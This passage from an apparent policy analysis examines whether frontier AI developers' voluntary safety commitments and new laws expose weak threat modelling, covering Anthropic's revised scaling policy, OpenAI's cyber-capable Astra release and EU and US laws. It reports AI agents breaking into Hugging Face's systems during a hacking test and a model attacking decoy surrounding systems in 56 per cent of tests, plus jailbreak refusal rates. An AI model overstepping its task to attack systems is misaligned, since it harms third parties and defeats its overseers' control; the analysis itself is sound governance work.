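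A report that doesn't mention a threat model should barely change a reader's estimate of whether the developer has one. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have a written threat model for biological misuse, but 45 of those 50 leave it out of their reports. Of the 95 developers whose reports don't mention a threat model, 50 don't have one. Reading such a report therefore raises the probability that its developer has no threat model from 50% to only about 53%.

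Chance that a silent developer has no threat model = 50 ÷ (50 + 45) = 53%

Before opening the report, the reader would have put the chance that the threat modelling was thin at 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a high rate of omission is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both left details about attackers out of their reports after publishing them elsewhere.

### What the exercise is good for

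Preparing a report can be useful even if the report doesn't expose weak threat modelling. According to the OECD, several participants found that preparing one clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Rakuten says the process gave its staff a shared vocabulary. Preferred Networks found that its sales teams could explain the company's safeguards to clients more easily.

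These accounts come from volunteers, in a handbook written to help more companies report, and nobody measured how the companies worked before and after reporting. The benefit is still plausible. It could extend to misuse if filling in the form brought a cloud company's security team together with the people who set its AI thresholds, but nothing in the form prompts the two groups to share information.

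Peer learning is another common argument. When the first reports were due, Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed a common format that would spread good practice and make companies' measures easier to compare. Companies can learn testing methods from one another's reports, but not how to build a threat model if the reports don't contain one.

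Companies may also learn what to write in a report without learning how to do the work behind it. The Japanese guide presents common features of the first reports as models for new ones. It suggests classifying risks as prohibited, high, medium or low, and lists threat modelling as a technique that a company might mention. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defines threat modelling as finding threats to a system, which doesn't clearly include threats that people could create by using the system. The handbook's worksheet also has sample answers based on real reports, though Ema and colleagues tell companies to adapt them to their own situation. The more closely companies follow these models, the harder it will be to tell from their reports which of them have done the work they describe.

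The form's flexibility attracted a wide range of participants. The 24 organisations came from eight countries and included consultancies and a school as well as frontier developers. A form that demanded detailed attack scenarios from everyone would have put many of them off. However, when Bogen and colleagues counted, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the form had filed a report. Meta and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Wide participation is a weaker defence of the form's flexibility when some of the developers whose models matter most for misuse do not file.

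In the handbook, Ema and colleagues tell companies never to leave a question blank, and to label each measure as implemented, in progress or not yet implemented. A company that wrote "not yet implemented" beside a question about biological misuse would tell the public more than most of the 2025 reports do, but it can do this only if the form includes such a question.

### Would better questions expose a missing threat model?

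Bogen and colleagues propose sub-questions to draw out more detail where the form invites vague replies. For risk identification and evaluation, they suggest asking whether a report covers the following points:

- how the organisation decides which risks come first
- which types of harm its governance covers, both at the frontier and in everyday use
- how independent its safety teams are from product teams and commercial pressure
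- who makes decisions in high-risk situations, and how staff can escalate a concern
- when in a product's life the organisation identifies, documents and approves risks, and who is responsible
- how the board oversees the work
- which measures go beyond the legal minimum

A developer that has never asked who might use its model to make a biological weapon could still address all seven points without mentioning an attacker, a step towards a weapon or a test result. It could reply that it covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and bias, and that it ranks risks by multiplying severity and likelihood on a five-point scale. It could say that its safety team reports to the chief executive, who can stop a release, and that the board receives a summary. It could add that it reviews risks at the design stage, before launch and every quarter afterwards, and that the law requires none of this.

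The sub-questions would still be an improvement. Asking about types of harm would have pressed Anthropic to name biological weapons and might have exposed the gap in Google's list. Asking how a company ranks risks could reveal more if the company had to explain one example, such as why it gave biological misuse a four instead of a two. But most of the sub-questions are about who is in charge. That matters less to someone looking for a threat model than to the customers and policymakers whom Bogen and colleagues also want to help.

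Some of their other proposals would do more. They want companies to answer within the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and to explain what each link contains. This would have made Anthropic's report far more useful. They also suggest adding quantitative measurements, which would help with misuse if companies reported uplift, but not if they reported more bias scores. Finally, they propose updating reports after a major change, such as a big jump in a model's abilities, instead of on a fixed schedule. This suits misuse better than a yearly report because an attacker's options change when a new model comes out.

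Their most useful proposal for this purpose is that companies disclose whether outsiders have audited any part of a report, who did so, when, and what they found. An auditor could confirm that a biological threat model exists and is up to date without publishing any of it.

The OECD could also use its reporting form to ask developers directly about their threat modelling. For each severe form of misuse that a developer considers relevant, it could ask whether the developer has a written threat model, what kind of attacker the model describes, when staff last revised it, who outside the company has read it, and what decision changed because of it. A developer might reply that its model describes a biology graduate working alone, that staff revised it in March, that two outside biologists read it, and that the company delayed a release by six weeks to add a filter as a result. This answer would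 give an attacker almost no help. It would also be short, which matters because some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed wanted a page limit.

If developers were asked directly about their threat models, silence would be much stronger evidence that they had none. Suppose that 40 of the 50 developers with a threat model would answer and the other ten would decline, while the 50 without one would either decline or admit that they had none.

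Chance that a developer which doesn't claim a threat model has none = 50 ÷ (50 + 10) = 83%

Some developers might lie, and the OECD doesn't check the substance of answers. But a former employee or an auditor could disprove a specific claim, such as that two outside biologists had read a particular document, much more easily than a general one, such as that the company takes misuse seriously.

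## Have the promises held, and what has binding law added?

The Seoul signatories' conduct is better evidence of how reliable their promises are than any form they have filled in. Their promise to publish a safety framework came due first and was the easiest to check.

### The Paris deadline

The deadline for publishing a framework was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Six of the original sixteen signatories missed it: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They still have no full framework, and neither do 01.AI and Minimax, which joined later. An early version of METR's list also shows Nvidia without a framework and labels xAI's a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that companies had fallen short.

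Some of the six could argue that they had nothing to assess, because the Commitments cover only frontier models and their models had fallen behind the most capable ones. That would not justify publishing no framework at all, since a company could have explained in a single page why none of its models counted as frontier AI and what would change that. The Commitments contain no procedure for removing a company that misses the deadline, and METR still lists all eight as having agreed to them.

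### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a framework on time, but its release of a model the following month led to the best-documented dispute about the Commitments. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use. *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, says Google published no safety testing information with the model. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card (a report on the model and its safety tests) because the release was "experimental".

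Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, without a model card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made in Seoul and, in 2023, to the US government. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported in August that Google had published a card about a month after the release, and that an AI governance expert had called it "meager".

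The second article covered *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind from 60 British lawmakers, published by PauseAI. The lawmakers complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. They called this a failure to honour the Seoul Commitments and asked Google for a timetable for future safety reports.

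Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Its spokesperson told TIME that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute and other outside testers. The company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other testers. But it also said it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 only after the release, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, a summary on an online forum.

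Google has a reasonable defence of the report's timing. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they do it, but they set no deadline for a report on each model. They also promised to use outside evaluators only "as appropriate", so testing by the institute after release doesn't clearly break the commitments. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse, though, because a criminal could use the model on 25 March whatever Google called it.

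Google's silence about who had tested the model is harder to defend. Under Commitment VIII, companies agree to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". Google could have kept that promise in April by saying in one sentence that the institute had not yet seen the model. It said so about five months after the release, and only under pressure from journalists and members of Parliament.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

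Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". This closely matched the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't keep below its threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic removed the language from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

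Anthropic now separates the commitments it will keep regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard by making a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

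Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors in building a highly capable model, or if it has yet to contain the risk and there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have done so. Neither condition covers the case where a pledge to stop would hurt the company most, when a model is dangerous and less careful rivals are close behind.

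Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.
- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.
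- Governments have moved slowly and now put competitiveness first.
- Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the old pledge was always weaker than it looked, because it had an exception for competitors' models. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals did less, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

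Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else has already done so, and treats it as a matter of trust. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first and still think it makes a release with unacceptable risks more likely. But they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

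Whether the new policy breaks the Seoul Commitments depends on what counts as Anthropic's threshold. Signatories may revise their approach if they explain the changes publicly, which Anthropic did at length. Anthropic could also say that it will tolerate a risk that adds little to what other companies' models already create, since the Seoul text lets companies consider "other relevant factors". On that reading, Anthropic has changed its threshold without breaking the commitments.

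But Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the added risk is small. Under its policy, Anthropic could report that a model gives terrorists substantial help with a new pathogen, that the company's filters can't reliably stop them, and that it will release the model anyway because a rival's model is just as dangerous. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, would have to approve the report. It is hard to see what the Seoul promise would still rule out in that case.

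Version 3.0 has advantages for outsiders who want to understand Anthropic's threat models. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that explains how it chooses which threats to assess, describes each one, and judges the risk left after safeguards. An outside reviewer has to examine the report only if it is significantly redacted and covers a model that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals, though they suggest that Anthropic may think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

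Anthropic has since moved back towards pausing, at least in tone. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in version 3.4 of its policy, dated 8 July 2026, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the six-week delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger.

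Anthropic paused after dropping its pledge, even though its stock market debut eleven days earlier had given it a strong incentive not to. That counts against the view that only a binding promise makes a company stop. But Anthropic did not tie the pause to a threshold, so outsiders have no stated test for when it should end.

### OpenAI releases a model at its Critical level

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a test of the same promise under a framework that still had fixed thresholds. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. It released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records.

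A model can reach Critical by exploiting unknown flaws unaided, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's evidence was strong. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a web file. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

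OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber functions restricted. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by security professionals and others doing defensive work, who would get access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on Astra's training to refuse harmful requests, programs that screen for misuse, and stricter limits on accounts that look risky.

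The Seoul Commitments allow this because they let the company judge whether its safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, warned the public when the model came close to it, and delayed parts of development and release. The case is a better example than most of the procedure that companies described in Seoul.

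The weak point is OpenAI's judgement about the remaining risk, because the company has not said how much risk would be too much. Its clearest figure is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get round the model's cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an extortion gang would keep trying after a refusal, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would probably succeed.

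Chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and this figure leaves out the screening programs and account monitoring, which could stop the gang after its second or third try. But the calculation shows why a refusal rate isn't enough to judge whether the risk is tolerable. A reader would need to know how often a persistent attacker gets past all the safeguards together, and what the attacker could do next.

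Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's account. Anyone with access to the public model can test its refusals, and the maintainers of the software in which Astra found two unknown flaws can confirm that the flaws are real. But outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's private benchmark or inspect the training it paused, so they have to trust its judgement that the remaining risk is low enough. The product also changed after the assessment. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model (OpenAI (2026)). These agents give criminals different opportunities from those a chatbot offers, so a judgement made on 1 September may need revising.

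OpenAI also had to consider a danger that involves no misuse, which a threat model limited to malicious users would have missed. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards and restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. It then built decoy targets to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

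### What the laws require

In all these cases, the company judged its own compliance. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws under which a public authority can also judge it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come from what such models can do. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

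The Code requires a developer to always consider four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks through a structured process. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, then uses them to model the risk and estimate its likelihood and severity. It sets acceptance criteria in advance, including measurable tiers of risk and a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

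A developer whose model writes good attack code therefore can't leave cyberattacks off its list, as it could under the Seoul Commitments, or merely "devote attention" to them, as under the Hiroshima Code. It has to write something like the hospital scenario, showing how the model's help could lead to the harm, and give its analysis to the European AI Office. The EU Code comes closer than either voluntary text to requiring a threat model. The developer still decides how detailed the scenarios should be and how much risk is acceptable, but officials can challenge its reasons.

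California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invented its test results could face a penalty.

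On misuse, the Californian law covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It might not cover an extortion gang's attack on a hospital if the gang used a model for advice at every step, though it would if the model carried out the attack alone and the damage were large enough. The EU's "cyber offence" covers both cases.

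New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, but it requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers identify? | Four named systemic risks and any others they find, with scenarios for each | Risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or other crimes, or loss of control | Catastrophic risks, defined along Californian lines |
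| What must they publish? | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks; the AI Office receives fuller versions | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A framework for managing catastrophic risks |
| Who can penalise them? | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The state's attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

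An American fine of a million dollars would not deter a developer worth hundreds of billions, although a public lawsuit over a false safety claim might. The European fines could be far larger. The EU, New York and California have not specified how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to stop.

### A framework written for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how Californian and European rules change what a company writes about risk. It uses the EU Code's four risk categories and California's figures for severe harm. Its definition of loss of control includes California's list of crimes, such as murder and extortion.

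The new document is also a better threat model in places. The old High level for cyberattacks described the target but not the attacker. The matching tier now refers to a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks that keep them from expanding their attacks. This would include helping a gang attack fifty hospitals instead of five.

OpenAI also explains why it does less work on nuclear weapons. An attacker would need nuclear material and specialised equipment, and much of the knowledge is classified, so OpenAI says it can't fully study the threat outside government. Most frameworks don't give this kind of reasoning when they leave out a risk.

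Other parts are less detailed. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four categories, but it doesn't publish the estimates. It has also set test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it doesn't disclose them. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand for threats such as influence operations. That may be right, since the harm depends on how many people a campaign reaches. Still, the law names harmful manipulation as a risk, and this has not yet led to a threshold for it.

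Companies now tend to keep one document for their legal duties and another for voluntary practices. OpenAI will continue to use its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. This may be a sensible way to handle different definitions. It also gives companies some protection. California penalises a developer for failing to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so a cautious lawyer would put modest promises in that document and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

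The two documents overlap in Astra's case. The top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same wording as the Critical level, and OpenAI promises in that framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI had released Astra without believing that the safeguards were adequate, it might have broken California law as well as its Seoul commitments.

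### Do the voluntary texts still matter?

One view is that the laws have overtaken the voluntary texts. The G7 presented the Hiroshima Code as a stopgap until governments had rules, and several now do. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. If that is right, the Seoul Commitments helped to spread a practice that legislators then made compulsory, and have largely served their purpose. In the introduction to its new framework, OpenAI cites Californian and European rules, technical standards and METR's early proposal for such frameworks, but neither the Seoul Commitments nor the Hiroshima Code.

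The opposing view is that the voluntary texts reach countries and companies that the laws do not. The Seoul signatories include companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. G42, an Emirati company, published a framework that describes the kind of attacker it is concerned about, although no Emirati law appears to have required this. Magic, a small American developer, did the same, although its revenue is probably far below the threshold for California's fuller duties. The Hiroshima Code is open to organisations of any size in many more countries.

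This argument is weaker in practice than in theory. Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Minimax and the Technology Innovation Institute are among the signatories that American and European regulators would find hardest to reach, and none of them has published the framework it promised. The EU's law also applies to developers outside Europe if they offer their models in the EU. G42 is nearly the only example of the Commitments working where the law may not.

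A better reason to keep the Seoul Commitments is the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the developer's thresholds. California requires a developer to publish its thresholds and follow its own framework, but does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The EU Code makes release depend on acceptable risk, but only for developers subject to European law, while companies from several continents made the Seoul promise. Anthropic's rewrite shows how easily a company can loosen that promise, but without the promise critics would have had less basis for holding the company to account.

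The laws may also change. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal system that would write the California and New York laws, and a pending Illinois law, into national legislation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Members of Congress had their own draft. A federal law could extend the state rules to the whole country or replace them with weaker ones. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes any broad measure that would override state laws.

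Amodei also wants the law to go further. In November 2026 he published principles for legislation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Scripps News reports that they include mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders, and stronger risk assessments that also cover models used only inside a company. California currently asks developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, which goes little further than the "if at all" wording in the Seoul Commitments. A testing requirement would have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, because Google would have needed an outside test first.
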